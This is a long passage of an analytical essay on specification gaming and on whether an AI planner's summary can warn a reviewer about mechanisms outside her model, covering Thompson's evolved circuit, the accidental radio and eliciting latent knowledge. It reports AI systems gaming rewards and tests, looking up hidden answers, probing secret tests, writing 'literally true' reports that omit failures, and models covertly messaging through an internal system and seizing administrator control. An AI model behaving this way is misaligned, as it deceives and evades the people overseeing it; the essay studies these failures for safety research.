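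Whether a description warns the designer also depends on its wording. "Raises the bottom face of the red block to the required height" accurately describes the flipped block, but it would not have warned anyone. The warnings in the table come from descriptions of what the system did in terms the designer could compare with her own idea of the task.

These verdicts are easy to reach for someone who already knows what went wrong. Lehman and colleagues warn about this *hindsight bias*, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once it has happened. The bias could also make a truthful summary look more useful than it would have been to a designer with a hundred results to read.

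### Thirty-two stories chosen from ninety

Lehman and colleagues published 32 of the 90 anecdotes that researchers sent them. The collection cannot be used to estimate how often specification gaming occurs, because nobody counted the experiments that went as expected.

Other collections have the same limitation. Krakovna compiled the master list announced in *Specification gaming examples in AI* from existing lists and new submissions, and included only behaviour that was clearly a hack. Dharna and colleagues present 26 cases, 16 of them newly documented accounts from the scientists involved. They mostly leave out staged tests of manipulative or coercive behaviour, which makes their collection more relevant here, but they still chose the cases for being surprising.

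The collections also omit exploits that nobody noticed, and probably most of those that nobody could explain. Dharna and colleagues include one partly explained exploit, from an experiment that trained two simulated robots and a third program that varied the resistance in their joints. The program's reward depended on the gap between the two robots' scores, which was supposed to make it set tasks that one robot could do and the other could learn. Instead, it appeared to make the task easy for one robot and very hard for the other. To do that, it had to tell the robots apart, and the researchers never fully established how it did so.

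Still, one well-documented case is enough to prove that something can happen, and similar cases have turned up independently. One research group removed the rule that ended a trial when a simulated humanoid fell over. The humanoid then dropped to the floor and pushed itself along with its hips, though the researchers had assumed that no robot could walk with its feet off the ground almost all the time. An earlier evolutionary search had found much the same trick for a six-legged robot, which flipped onto its back.

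### Whether the real world has anything like a simulator bug

Real life has no simulator bugs, but the aircraft brake is still relevant to a reviewer of real plans if the bug reflects a more general problem. Krakovna and colleagues argue this about a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They identify the underlying problem as "a failure of abstraction that can be exploited by the agent", rather than the bug itself. The robot's designers had made a false assumption about the simulated physics, as the designers in the traffic example did about the routing software.

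Both groups of designers rely on an incomplete model, but the consequences differ. If a plan exploits an error in a simulator, trying the plan in the real world will reveal the error. Feldt's brake would have failed on its first real landing. Dharna and colleagues describe a program that learned to play the video game Doom inside a neural network's imitation of the game. It moved in ways that stopped the imitation monsters' fireballs from forming, which the real game doesn't allow. A reviewer has the opposite problem when a plan uses a real mechanism missing from her model, because the plan will work.

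Cases in physical equipment are better evidence for that second situation. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported trying to evolve a circuit that would produce a steady signal of 25,000 cycles a second. They used real components but withheld capacitors, which normally set the timing, to see whether evolved circuits would use physical properties that designers ignore, as Adrian Thompson's earlier circuit had. Their scoring program sampled the output for two milliseconds, or 50 cycles. One circuit scored almost perfectly, although an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated. It was a radio that used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified radio waves from nearby computers, which happened to be stable for long enough to score well.

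The radio failed at its intended task, but a neural network that DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained to control a fusion reactor succeeded. It used magnetic coils to hold a hot plasma stable for two seconds. Some of those coils were intended for another purpose, and using them this way put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. According to Martin Riedmiller, who led the research, the physicists were surprised that this worked at all and asked the team never to do it again.

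The way the plan succeeded was missing from the physicists' model, but they already knew how those coils would harm the machine. A summary that named the coils would have been enough for them to object. DeepMind's researchers had left the strain on the machine out of the reward. They later removed the coils from the controller's permitted actions and retrained it.

A system that acts in the real world may also be able to change its own objective, through a channel that many designers assume is closed. Krakovna and colleagues point out that every objective has a physical form, such as a file on a computer or a preference in somebody's head. Lehman and colleagues describe a program-repair system that evolved candidate programs and compared their output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, which left the scoring program with nothing to compare, so it gave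 every candidate a perfect score.

### Move 37 and the flipped block

Krakovna and colleagues place Move 37 and the flipped Lego block on one spectrum of unexpected solutions. The same kind of search produces welcome novelty when the specification is correct and gaming when it is wrong. They add that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them".

This is true if "objective" means ignoring what the designer wanted. In Go, winning under the rules is the whole aim, so a legal winning move cannot defeat the purpose of the rules. The Lego reward was only a substitute for an aim that the designers had not fully written down, so anyone who calls the flip a failure has to refer to that aim. This is often easy in practice, as it is with the flipped block, which was clearly not stacked.

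Warning a reviewer about a missing mechanism can be harder when the mechanism is new. In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that assembled virtual experiments from standard optical equipment to look for complex forms of entanglement, a quantum link between particles. He allowed it two crystals, each able to produce a pair of photons in any of three matching states (for example, both red, both green or both blue). Two pairs give 3 × 3 = 9 combinations, so Krenn took nine dimensions to be the upper limit, but the program found an entangled state with ten.

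Such a result looks like a fault in the simulator, as the carbon atoms had been. Krenn needed several days of discussion with his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, to understand that it was genuine. He had assumed that each crystal would produce one pair of photons. In the program's arrangement, either the first crystal produced all the photons or the second did, and the two possibilities were in superposition. The source of the photons therefore became another property that could be entangled. Leonard Mandel's laboratory had used a related technique in the early 1990s, but Krenn did not know of it, and nobody had applied it to this kind of problem.

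One spectrum therefore combines two separate questions, whether the designer wanted the result and whether her model already contained the mechanism:

| | Wanted result | Unwanted result |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism in the designer's model | Move 37 | Flipped Lego block |
| Mechanism missing from the model | Krenn's experiment | Aircraft brake |

A *novelty flag*, a warning that a plan depends on something outside the reviewer's model, could at best distinguish between the two rows. It would miss the flipped block and flag Krenn's experiment. A reviewer who rejected every flagged plan would have lost a discovery that later led to new experiments in several laboratories.

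### How often models use a known loophole

Researchers must give a system an opportunity to cheat in order to measure how often it will take it, as Malmqvist did with his edit command. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) created such opportunities in eight settings in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. In one, a language model had to complete several tasks, each described in its own file, but one file was empty. A checking program tested only whether every task had an answer in the right format. The model counted as gaming the specification if it invented an answer without mentioning that the description was missing. In another setting, a model could reach its sales quota only by recording an invalid sale. In two more, it had to write code that would pass a set of tests, one of which required a wrong result.

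Every leading model gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. The researchers also compared four pairs of models, each made up of a model and a version of it with further reinforcement learning training in reasoning. This training raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%. These increases are relative, so a 170% rise would take a model from gaming 10% of opportunities to 27%. The average increase was larger in the coding settings (301%) than in the others (43%).

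Part of the increase may be due to greater ability, because before this training some models could not get far enough in the more complicated settings to cheat. The increase was smallest for a pair whose first model had already learned from examples of reasoning.

Giving models a way to abandon an impossible task greatly reduced gaming by OpenAI's and xAI's models, but made little difference to the others or slightly increased it. Explicitly forbidding the exploit reduced gaming by every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Gaming nearly disappeared in the sales setting but fell much less in the coding settings. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues expect such instructions to work less well in real use, because nobody would know every possible exploit and so could not forbid them all by name.

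Other tests give very different figures. In Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the share of cases in which models used loopholes ranged from 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5) to 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero). *EvilGenie* (2025) found explicit reward hacking by the coding agents Codex and Claude Code. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling such results into one rate, because the tests differ in what they count and in how much of the scoring code a model can see.

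It is also unclear whether more capable models cheat more. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review published by the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, reports two studies that found they do in most model families and a third that found the opposite. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examined five existing sets of tests and found that violations generally became more common with successive releases, up to the arrival of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. It cautions that the rates also depend on the loopholes in each task.

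For a reviewer worried about unmodelled channels, most of these tests share a more basic limit. The probability that a system exploits a loophole is

P(exploit) = P(find) × P(use, once found).

How often a system exploits a loophole depends on whether it discovers the loophole and on its propensity to use it. A 10% exploitation rate could come from a model that always finds the loophole and uses it one time in ten, or from one that finds it one time in ten and always uses it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues chose exploits that require little skill to compare the propensity of weak and strong models.

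*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) comes closer to testing discovery. It hides loopholes in 21 games, and the results vary widely, partly because some loopholes are easier to find than others. But the experimenters planted the loopholes, so none could be missing from their own model. Tests of this kind can show that a system found something it had not been told about, but not whether it would find something its testers had never considered.

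### Loopholes that nobody had planted

Evidence of that kind has to come from experiments that went wrong. One of the clearest examples comes from NetHack, a computer game in which the player explores a dungeon. The task was to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down, but the scoring program checked only whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the player. A new training method, which used a language model's estimates of progress as part of the reward, was scored as succeeding in 40% of attempts, more than any earlier method. The researchers found that the trained program stayed on the first level, where it hunted and ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations. Hallucination makes monsters look like other characters at random, and sooner or later one next to the player looked like the Oracle.

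Earlier methods had faced the same task without finding its loophole. The researchers suspect that the new method explored the game more thoroughly. The case is more informative than most anecdotes because it compares stronger and weaker searches on a loophole that nobody had planted, though one comparison cannot establish a trend.

A team that works on programming puzzles had a similar surprise. Each puzzle supplies a function f, and the solver must write a function g such that f(g()) is true. *reward hacking*, the team's account, reports that OpenAI's model gpt-oss-120b did suspiciously well on a new collection of hard puzzles. It was exploiting the programming language to make the check return true. For example, Python lets a programmer define an object that counts as equal to anything. The team had never seen this in its 2024 experiments, but the new puzzles were harder, so the model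 may not be the only reason for the change.

Testers of AI agents have since reported many unplanned exploits. NIST, the US standards agency, describes models that changed the scoring code or used internet searches to look up the answers to a test. In an early version of one task in *Incident-Arena* (2026), an agent managed to run its own code on the machine that did the grading. Rogero lists further cases from 2026:

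- In March, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes worked out which test it was taking, then looked for the encrypted answers online. It recovered them twice and failed 16 times.
- In June, the evaluation organisation METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had hidden exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests.
- Also in June, the software company Cursor used a model to audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a set of programming tasks. It judged that 63% of the successful solutions had retrieved a known answer.

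The last of these is better evidence that systems tend to use exploits than that they can discover them. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) cites a 2025 report by Jacob Kahn of loopholes in the code repositories used for a related test, so people in the field already knew of the general weakness. An exploit can surprise people only until they hear of it, and later counts measure how many systems still use it.

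In the longest-lasting surprise in Rogero's review, OpenAI's models passed messages to one another through an internal software-management system for more than two months, and they later gained administrator control of it. OpenAI found out only when the activity crashed the system in early July 2026. Engineers then removed the access and repaired the faults, but within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system.

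None of these exploits depended on unknown science. NetHack players know about hallucination, and any security engineer knows that a shared system can carry messages. The designers overlooked a mechanism they could have understood at once, as the clinic manager did with his referral form. The cases are good evidence that AI systems can find channels their overseers have overlooked, but none is an example of strong uncontainability. That absence is weaker evidence than it looks, because a mechanism nobody understood would be unlikely to appear in a collection of explained exploits, and at OpenAI even an ordinary channel stayed hidden until something broke.

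## A design reviewed with its full blueprint: Thompson's evolved circuit

In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used artificial evolution to produce an electronic circuit that worked in a surprising way. The circuit has been well studied by people who had its entire design, but it still has no complete explanation. It did what Thompson wanted, so the case is more like Krenn's experiment than the aircraft brake. In many of the other cases, a fuller account might have warned the designers. Thompson, however, already had every setting of his circuit, and the wiring diagram drawn from those settings still left out cells that the circuit needed.

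### Telling two tones apart without a clock

Thompson describes the experiment in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*. He used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip made of many small cells. The user loads a string of bits that sets what each cell does and how the cells connect. His chip had 64 × 64 cells, of which he used a 10 × 10 corner. Each cell receives signals from its four neighbours and can compute a simple logical function of them. It can send each neighbour either the result or a signal from another neighbour. Eighteen bits set one cell, so 1,800 bits describe the whole circuit, and there are 2¹⁸⁰⁰ (about 10⁵⁴²) possible designs.

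The circuit's one input was a square wave, a voltage that alternates between low and high, at either 1 kHz or 10 kHz (1,000 or 10,000 cycles a second). Its one output was supposed to stay at 5 volts for one frequency and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the wave with a clock signal or a capacitor that charges at a known rate, but Thompson allowed neither. A cell passes on a signal in less than five billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower wave lasts at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

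Evolution started from 50 random strings of bits. A computer loaded each string onto the real chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the output voltage. Apart from scaling, the score was

score = | average output at 1 kHz − average output at 10 kHz |

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counted, so either tone could produce the high voltage. Thompson also added small corrections so that a circuit that merely copied its input to its output scored zero. Without the corrections, slight measurement effects raised the scores of these useless circuits, and the search got stuck on them.

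The best circuit of each generation went into the next unchanged. The other 49 were offspring of circuits chosen at random, with higher scorers more likely to be picked, and each offspring had an average of 2.7 bits altered at random. Each test took about five seconds, so 5,000 generations took between two and three weeks. The best circuit of the first generation produced a constant 5 volts whatever its input. By generation 3,500, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an *oscilloscope*, an instrument that displays a voltage as it changes, and the last rare spikes disappeared at about generation 4,100.

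### Why digital logic was the wrong model

Engineers usually describe this kind of chip as logic, in which every signal is 0 or 1 and a cell computes something like "A and B". Described that way, the 1,800 bits look like part of a closed rule set.

But each cell is really a small group of transistors that strongly amplifies its input. Its output normally settles at the high or low voltage, which engineers call 1 and 0, but it takes time to get there and passes through every voltage in between. The logical description is accurate only if the designer follows certain rules. The most important one concerns loops, where a cell's output travels round the circuit and affects its own input. Designers let signals complete a loop only at set moments, usually the ticks of a clock, so that the cells have time to settle.

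Thompson imposed no such rule, because he wanted evolution to freely use the silicon's physical behaviour. At generation 220 the best circuit's output contained a ripple faster than the chip could switch between 0 and 1. By generation 2,550 its waveforms "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". The final circuit has many loops and no clock.

The bits therefore specify everything a designer can set. But the circuit's behavior also depends on voltages, delays and stray electrical effects, which the bits do not specify. The hospital's interface for linen deliveries was incomplete in the same way.

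### Tracing the wires, then clamping the cells

To find out which of the 100 cells mattered, Thompson first traced every path through wires and cells to the output. He counted an input as a possible influence even if the cell's logical function ignored it, because nobody knew exactly how such cells behave in loops without a clock. Even with these inputs counted, only about half of the cells and wires had a path to the output.

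His second step was a *clamp test*, holding one part of a system fixed to see whether the system's behaviour depends on it. A program chose a cell at random, fixed its function's output at 0 or 1, and scored the circuit again. If the score fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the clamp in place and tried another cell, building up the largest set it could hold fixed without changing the circuit's behaviour.

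Thompson ended up with 32 cells that contributed to the behaviour. Some of them, which he shaded grey, had no path to the output and were therefore missing from the diagram he had made by tracing wires. Clamping a grey cell in the top left corner had a small effect, such as stray pulses in the output or a short delay when the tone changed. Clamping the grey cell at the bottom right severely damaged the circuit's performance, although no neighbouring cell used the result of its function.

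The wiring diagram showed the design accurately but still led to the wrong conclusion about these cells. In the terms used for the clinic, it was a model with missing arrows, and the circuit depended on at least one of them. The clamp test showed that the arrows existed but didn't identify them. Thompson could only suggest that the grey cells might affect their neighbours through the shared power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

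The test worked because Thompson applied it to the physical chip. If he had clamped the grey cells on paper, the diagram would have shown no change. Likewise, when the clinic manager held referrals at 80 and recalculated the wait, he used only the links in his own formula.

His program also missed several cells in the top left corner. Clamping any one of them made no measurable difference, but clamping them all made the circuit noticeably worse. Suppose the program can detect a fall of 1% from one step to the next, and each of five cells contributes 0.4%. It will accept all five clamps and leave the circuit 2% worse. Thompson dealt with such cells by hand, watching the oscilloscope for several minutes after each clamp. More basically, the program could clamp only the 100 cells on its list, but the circuit also depended on the temperature of the room and the particular piece of silicon.

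Thompson tested these two dependences separately. Placing a 60-watt light bulb beside the chip, or opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening, shifted the circuit's response to different frequencies and made its output for one of the two tones slightly unsteady. The circuit worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C that had occurred during evolution. When he loaded the final population onto a different corner of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7%. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect behaviour. The circuit was thus less fragile than many retellings suggest. Lehman and colleagues, for example, write that it worked only in the laboratory's temperature conditions.

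Thompson explains that, to be able to understand a system, conventional designers break it into parts and restrict how those parts can interact. Ordinary circuit diagrams are still reliable because the designers kept to these restrictions. A reviewer who receives a blueprint therefore also needs to know whether the design follows such restrictions.

### How the circuit measures a pulse while nothing moves

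In *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’* (1998), Thompson's colleague Paul Layzell wrote that finding out exactly how the tone discriminator works might be impossible, and that time spent on speculative results might be wasted. A year later, he and Thompson published a second analysis that explained most of the circuit.

They first drew it as a logic diagram, temporarily assuming that the cells behaved as ordinary logic gates, and divided it into three parts, A, B and C. The diagram described the circuit well for the half of each cycle when its input is high. A 1 on either input of an "or" gate makes the output 1 whatever the other input is, and a 0 on either input of an "and" gate makes the output 0. When the circuit's input is high, a cascade of gates fixed in this way breaks every loop in parts A and B. Both parts settle within 20 billionths of a second and stay fixed until the input falls. Part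 C, which supplies the output, holds its value in a loop of its own.

Thompson and Layzell then found that the circuit can classify a single pulse by its length. The high half of a cycle lasts 500 microseconds at 1 kHz and 50 microseconds at 10 kHz. Within 200 nanoseconds after a pulse ends, the output takes the value that matches the pulse's length. The circuit has somehow measured that length, although all its parts were static throughout.

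They found this hard to believe, so they checked it. The chip's power consumption dropped to its resting level during a pulse. They routed internal signals to the outside one at a time, which sometimes stopped the circuit from working, and saw no activity in any loop. They also built a detector from two spare cells to look for pulses too brief to observe from outside, and it found none. A computer simulation never reproduced the circuit's success, however they varied the delays, and neither did a copy built from separate chips.

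They found another clue in the circuit's ancestry. The first circuit in the run to respond to frequency at all gave a low output during a pulse, then oscillated at one of two rates depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower rate. The two had identical logic diagrams. The mutations between them had changed details such as the source of an input that a cell's function did not use. A reviewer comparing the diagrams would have found no difference, even though only the later circuit could do any part of the task.

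The final circuit works in a similar way. The length of a pulse changes the state part A is in when the pulse ends, which affects how A oscillates over the next 100 billionths of a second. Parts B and C turn that difference into a steady output. Thompson and Layzell successfully simulated this second stage, and the simulation depended critically on how long signals took to travel from A to B and C. All the grey cells lie on or beside the paths of those signals, and changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the grey cells. Thompson and Layzell concluded that the grey cells fine-tune these delays.

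The physical property that records the length of the pulse remains unknown. Thompson and Layzell ruled out hidden circuit activity, heating of the chip by its own current, and *metastability*, in which a gate hovers between 0 and 1. They guessed that a tiny unintended capacitance somewhere in the chip slowly charges or discharges during the pulse.

Popular accounts usually present the grey cells as the mystery, and a version that has circulated since 1997 differs from Thompson's findings. In it, five of the circuit's 37 logic gates have no connection to the rest, the circuit stops working if they lose power, and evolution must have exploited some subtle electromagnetic effect. Thompson counted 32 cells, and he tested cells by holding their outputs constant, not by cutting their power. For most of the grey cells, this caused only minor faults. Two of the circuit's signals passed through the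 grey cell that mattered most, so it was hardly disconnected. Electromagnetic coupling was one of Thompson's two early suggestions. The later analysis explained the cells' role in terms of delays but did not settle which physical interaction changes the delays. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021) is more careful and describes parts that seemed unnecessary to the human eye but were essential.

### A reassurance without a full explanation

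An engineer who wanted to use this circuit would worry more about whether it might fail after a year than about how it works. Each candidate was tested for only five seconds during evolution. Some circuits with loops behave normally for a long time and then suddenly change because of their internal dynamics, and a five-second test would not expose them.

Thompson and Layzell concluded that long-term failures of this kind are highly unlikely, even though they did not know what measures the pulse. The circuit's logic returns to the same fixed state every time the input goes high, which happens 1,000 or 10,000 times a second, so a disturbance in the loops has no opportunity to build up over hours or days.

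The argument is weaker than the seL4 proof because it relies on the logic diagram, which is accurate while the input is high, and on measurements that agreed with the diagram. Like the proof, it rules out a whole class of failures without listing them. The reset applies to the logic but not to the unidentified property, which must carry information through the reset for the circuit to judge the pulse. The argument therefore doesn't rule out failures caused by that property drifting as the chip ages. An engineer still could not fully verify a circuit whose timing nobody understands, but she would know which failures to look for.

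### Circuits that used the laboratory

Thompson's grey cells were at least part of the design, but other evolved circuits from Sussex depended on objects that no blueprint of the circuit would include. Layzell built a board on which about 1,500 electronic switches could join transistors in almost any arrangement, and used it to evolve a NOT gate, which gives a high output for a low input and vice versa. One evolved circuit worked almost perfectly without using the 0-volt line that it should have needed. Current was reaching 0 volts through the oscilloscope Layzell was using to observe the circuit, which stopped working when he unplugged the instrument.

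The accidental radio came from the same board. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell report 20 attempts to evolve an oscillator from ten transistors. Ten succeeded, coming within 1% of the target frequency. Because a network of transistors rarely starts to oscillate by chance, the score also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was just noise. This gave amplifiers an advantage, so a radio could score well. Many of the circuits that failed to oscillate were so sensitive that their output voltage rose when a hand came close.

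The successful oscillators also depended on odd things. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. Some circuits stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Once reloaded, such a circuit worked whether the iron was on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order, which suggests that it relied on electrical charge left by that sequence. The researchers discovered the iron's role only because somebody happened to unplug it, which was in effect a clamp test.

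Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because the simulation's programmer must decide in advance which influences can reach the circuit. *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, which they wrote with colleagues, compares a simulated search to spelling new words with existing letters, whereas a physical search can add new letters.

### Attempts to repeat the work

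*Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), by other researchers, confirms the general pattern. It reports evolved circuits whose frequencies varied with temperature and from one piece of silicon to another. The work then became hard to continue because the manufacturer discontinued Thompson's series of chips and the industry stopped publishing how its bit strings control the hardware. Hackaday's *yo dawg i heard you like fpgas* (2019) describes how students at Cornell worked around this by programming a modern FPGA to imitate the old one. This imitation copies the old chip's logic but not its silicon, so it could not be used to look for the missing timing mechanism.

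Engineers outside the industry eventually worked out the bit format of another chip, the Lattice iCE40. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) used this chip to evolve an oscillator like one that Thompson had made before the tone discriminator. Their circuit produced no output on two of three other chips of the same model, and on the third it ran at a completely different frequency. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency enormously until the output stopped, but the circuit worked normally again once the chip cooled. A simple hand-made oscillator ran on all four chips tested, at 9.4 to 9.9 million cycles a second, so ordinary differences between chips only slightly altered it but were enough to stop the evolved design.

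*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) repeated the tone experiment on the Lattice chip and obtained a working discriminator. Earlier, *Evolution in Materio* had reported a discriminator that evolved in a physical material instead of a grid of logic cells. It separated 100 Hz from 5 kHz, although some attempts failed. Thompson's success was therefore not unique to his chip. But the new discriminators may keep time in other ways, so they do not show what measured the pulse in his circuit.

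### A process that wrote no explanation

Thompson's case is good evidence that a reviewer can read a complete design correctly and still miss something it depends on. It offers little evidence about what a planner could tell her, because evolution produces no explanation of why a design works. It left only the sequence of earlier circuits, and Thompson and Layzell had to work out which step mattered.

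A planner able to describe its own method might have warned Thompson that the delays beside certain cells were critical. That is far less than a full theory of the circuit, but more than the wiring diagram showed. To give this warning, the planner would need to have represented those delays in some form. An engineer who deliberately stored a pulse's length in a stray capacitance would have to know that the capacitance was there, but a planner that reached the same 1,800 bits by trial and error might have recorded only that they scored well.

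## Whether a plan summary can report a mechanism its reader lacks

A planning program that writes in ordinary language could do better than the process that produced Thompson's circuit, and might warn a reviewer that its plan depends on something outside her model. For a summary to contain a useful novelty flag of this kind, the planner must:

- represent the channel;
- know that the reviewer does not;
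- keep the channel when it shortens the plan;
- be able to express it in terms the reviewer can learn;
- have a motive to report it.

The flag requires all five conditions to hold. If each held for 80% of plans, independently of the others, all five would hold for 0.8⁵ of plans, or about a third.

### Representing the channel

A planner cannot report a mechanism unless it represents that mechanism internally. The five-in-a-row networks that crashed their opponents probably had no such representation, because they could win without representing computer memory.

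It is harder to say when a program does represent something. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives two informal criteria: some feature of the program's computation should reliably track the fact, and this tracking should improve the program's performance. The clinic's planning program meets these criteria if it has a variable for weekly referrals and uses it to forecast a 40% shorter wait.

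Suppose instead that the program has learned only that long forms go with short waits in other clinics' records. It can't tell the manager about referrals, but it can report that its forecast drops from 40% to 12% if the clinic keeps the old letter. That would be enough to make him ask what the form does. A planner can therefore give a useful warning without a full model of why its plan works.

Asking a program about itself is not a reliable way to find out what it represents. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), researchers asked language models to predict their own behaviour from a description of a situation. The correlation between these predictions and what the models did was only 0.04, where 1 would be perfect, and the models understated their harmful behaviour. Making them choose between two situations raised the correlation to 0.22. A planner could do better than this, since describing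 a plan already made may be easier than predicting one's behaviour.

### Knowing what the reviewer lacks

A planner may include a mechanism in its model and assume that everyone else does too. Similarly, an analyst who drops incomplete records from a data set changes the population that the results describe, but if she always does this, she may not think it worth mentioning. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses this example of a choice that may be reasonable but still deserves the user's judgement.

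The reviewer can describe what she has taken into account, even though she can't list what she has overlooked. If the clinic manager gives the program his graph, staff → capacity → waiting time, the program can search its own graph for other paths to waiting time and report any that matter to the forecast. It would have to match the two graphs correctly, which includes recognizing that he treats referrals as a constant.

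Schut and colleagues could make this kind of comparison when they tested AlphaZero's concepts for novelty because chess players leave a record of their moves, but hospital managers don't leave a comparable record of what they consider when they read a plan.

### Keeping the channel in a short summary

Suppose the program does represent referrals and knows that the manager has overlooked them. It could still produce this summary:

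> The clinic will hire staff and offer 85 appointments a week instead of 80. A more detailed online form will replace the referral letter, so specialists will know more about each patient. New patients' wait will fall by more than 25% within a year. Other clinics that made both changes had similar results.

The manager will naturally conclude from the summary that the new staff shorten the wait and that the form helps the specialists. Even if every sentence in it is true, the summary leaves out the fall in referrals and the patients who would no longer arrive. Without that fall, the plan would miss its target of 25%.

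The 25% figure is a clue, because the manager's formula gives 12%. But he may assume that the program has better data on how quickly the new staff will work. If the summary had only "a shorter wait" in place of the figure, the sentence would still be true but the clue would be gone.

Two more sentences would be enough to flag the missing mechanism: "With the old letter, the wait would fall by only 12%. The form is expected to cut referrals from 80 to 57 a week, whereas your model keeps them at 80." The summary's writer has to choose facts by how much the outcome depends on them and by whether the reader already knows them.

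An experiment in *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) produced the same kind of omission. An AI agent had to reconcile a fixed set of orders with evidence of delivery and then submit a report. It could make its results look better by excluding some required orders from its scope. Its report was then "literally true", so a monitor that read only the report had little evidence of the omission. An agent that had honestly failed could even look worse, because its report overstated its accuracy.

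Ordinary reports by agents leave out most of what the agents did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared 5,115 reports with logs of the sessions they described. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions. Most of the rest may have been routine, and a report that covered everything would be as long as the log. But a channel essential to the plan can depend on a single action, such as replacing a form. If agents chose at random which actions to report, that action would have less than a one in ten chance of appearing.

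The study gives only weak evidence that these omissions matter. Reports were about 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

Shortening a record can also introduce errors. When an agent's record grows too long to process, the agent writes a summary for its next session. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026), AI readers confirmed that 1.2–2.4% of these summaries contained restrictions the record did not support, and 0.1–1.3% contained unsupported permissions. The readers checked only summaries that an automatic rule had flagged, so the true rates may be higher.

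The seL4 developers' account of the security proof kept the important limitation that the proof did not cover leaks through timing.

### Using terms the reviewer can learn

A short description works when the reviewer already has the necessary concepts. The clinic manager knows what a referral is, and the grandmasters knew how every chess piece moves. Anyone writing a summary for the person from the eleventh century would have to teach him how pressure affects temperature before explaining the air conditioner.

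Christiano and colleagues imagine a harder case, in which an AI system corrupts a camera's memory through a property of transistors that people don't understand. Even then, a reviewer may not need the explanation, because she can reject the plan once she is told that the camera will stop showing what is in the room. A flag can therefore leave a mechanism unexplained if it states a consequence in familiar terms.

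Describing a plan's consequences in familiar terms works better for harms than for benefits. The manager can reject a plan once he learns that it will leave sick people untreated, whatever the cause. If he hears only that the plan will help patients through a mechanism he cannot follow, he has to trust the planner or test the plan. Some consequences are also hard to put in familiar terms. A reader in 1930 who was told that a gas would thin the ozone layer would also have needed an explanation of how ultraviolet light damages skin.

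### The guarded diamond

A program has a motive to report a channel if its training or instructions favour reporting it. Developers often train programs on people's approval of their answers. Christiano and colleagues explain why this training can fail even if the program has the right information, and call the task of getting it to report that information *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK).

In one example, an AI system controls the many mechanisms of a vault that protects a diamond, and a camera films the room. The system's predictor takes recent video and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions protect the diamond, while others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera. The actions are too complicated for anyone to follow, and all the videos look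 the same.

The predictor has to account for the tampering to predict the false picture. The designers therefore add a second output, the *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on simple cases where people are confident of the answer and hope it will also answer honestly in difficult ones.

At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training:

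- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's information into human terms. For example, the predictor might record what occupies each point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag". The translator finds the diamond's position and reports which description fits.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that answer.

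Let x be the video and actions that a person sees, and z the predictor's internal state. The translator answers D(z) and the simulator answers H(x). If people label the training examples by looking at x, every label is H(x). Both reporters match the labels when people are right, because D(z) = H(x), but only the simulator matches them when people are wrong and D(z) differs from H(x).

Suppose people label 1,000 examples and get 20 wrong. The simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the translator matches 980. If the designers remove the 20 mistakes, both reporters match all the remaining 980. Labelling more examples this way cannot help, because none of them can favour the translator.

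In the clinic, the manager might train the program by approving summaries that seem accurate to him. He approves a summary that credits the new staff because it fits his model. But he believes 80 referrals arrive every week, so he may mark a summary that mentions a fall in referrals as a mistake. His approval then rewards the program for describing the clinic as he imagines it. Counting the referrals a year later would correct this, but he would first have to think of doing so.

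This argument does not prove that training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues consider it plausible that translating is the most natural way for a reporter to answer, and say only that it isn't obvious which kind of reporter training would find. They want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a proposal if they find one coherent counterexample. An engineer who only needs a method to work on today's systems could reasonably accept a lower standard.

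### Proposed remedies and their position in 2026

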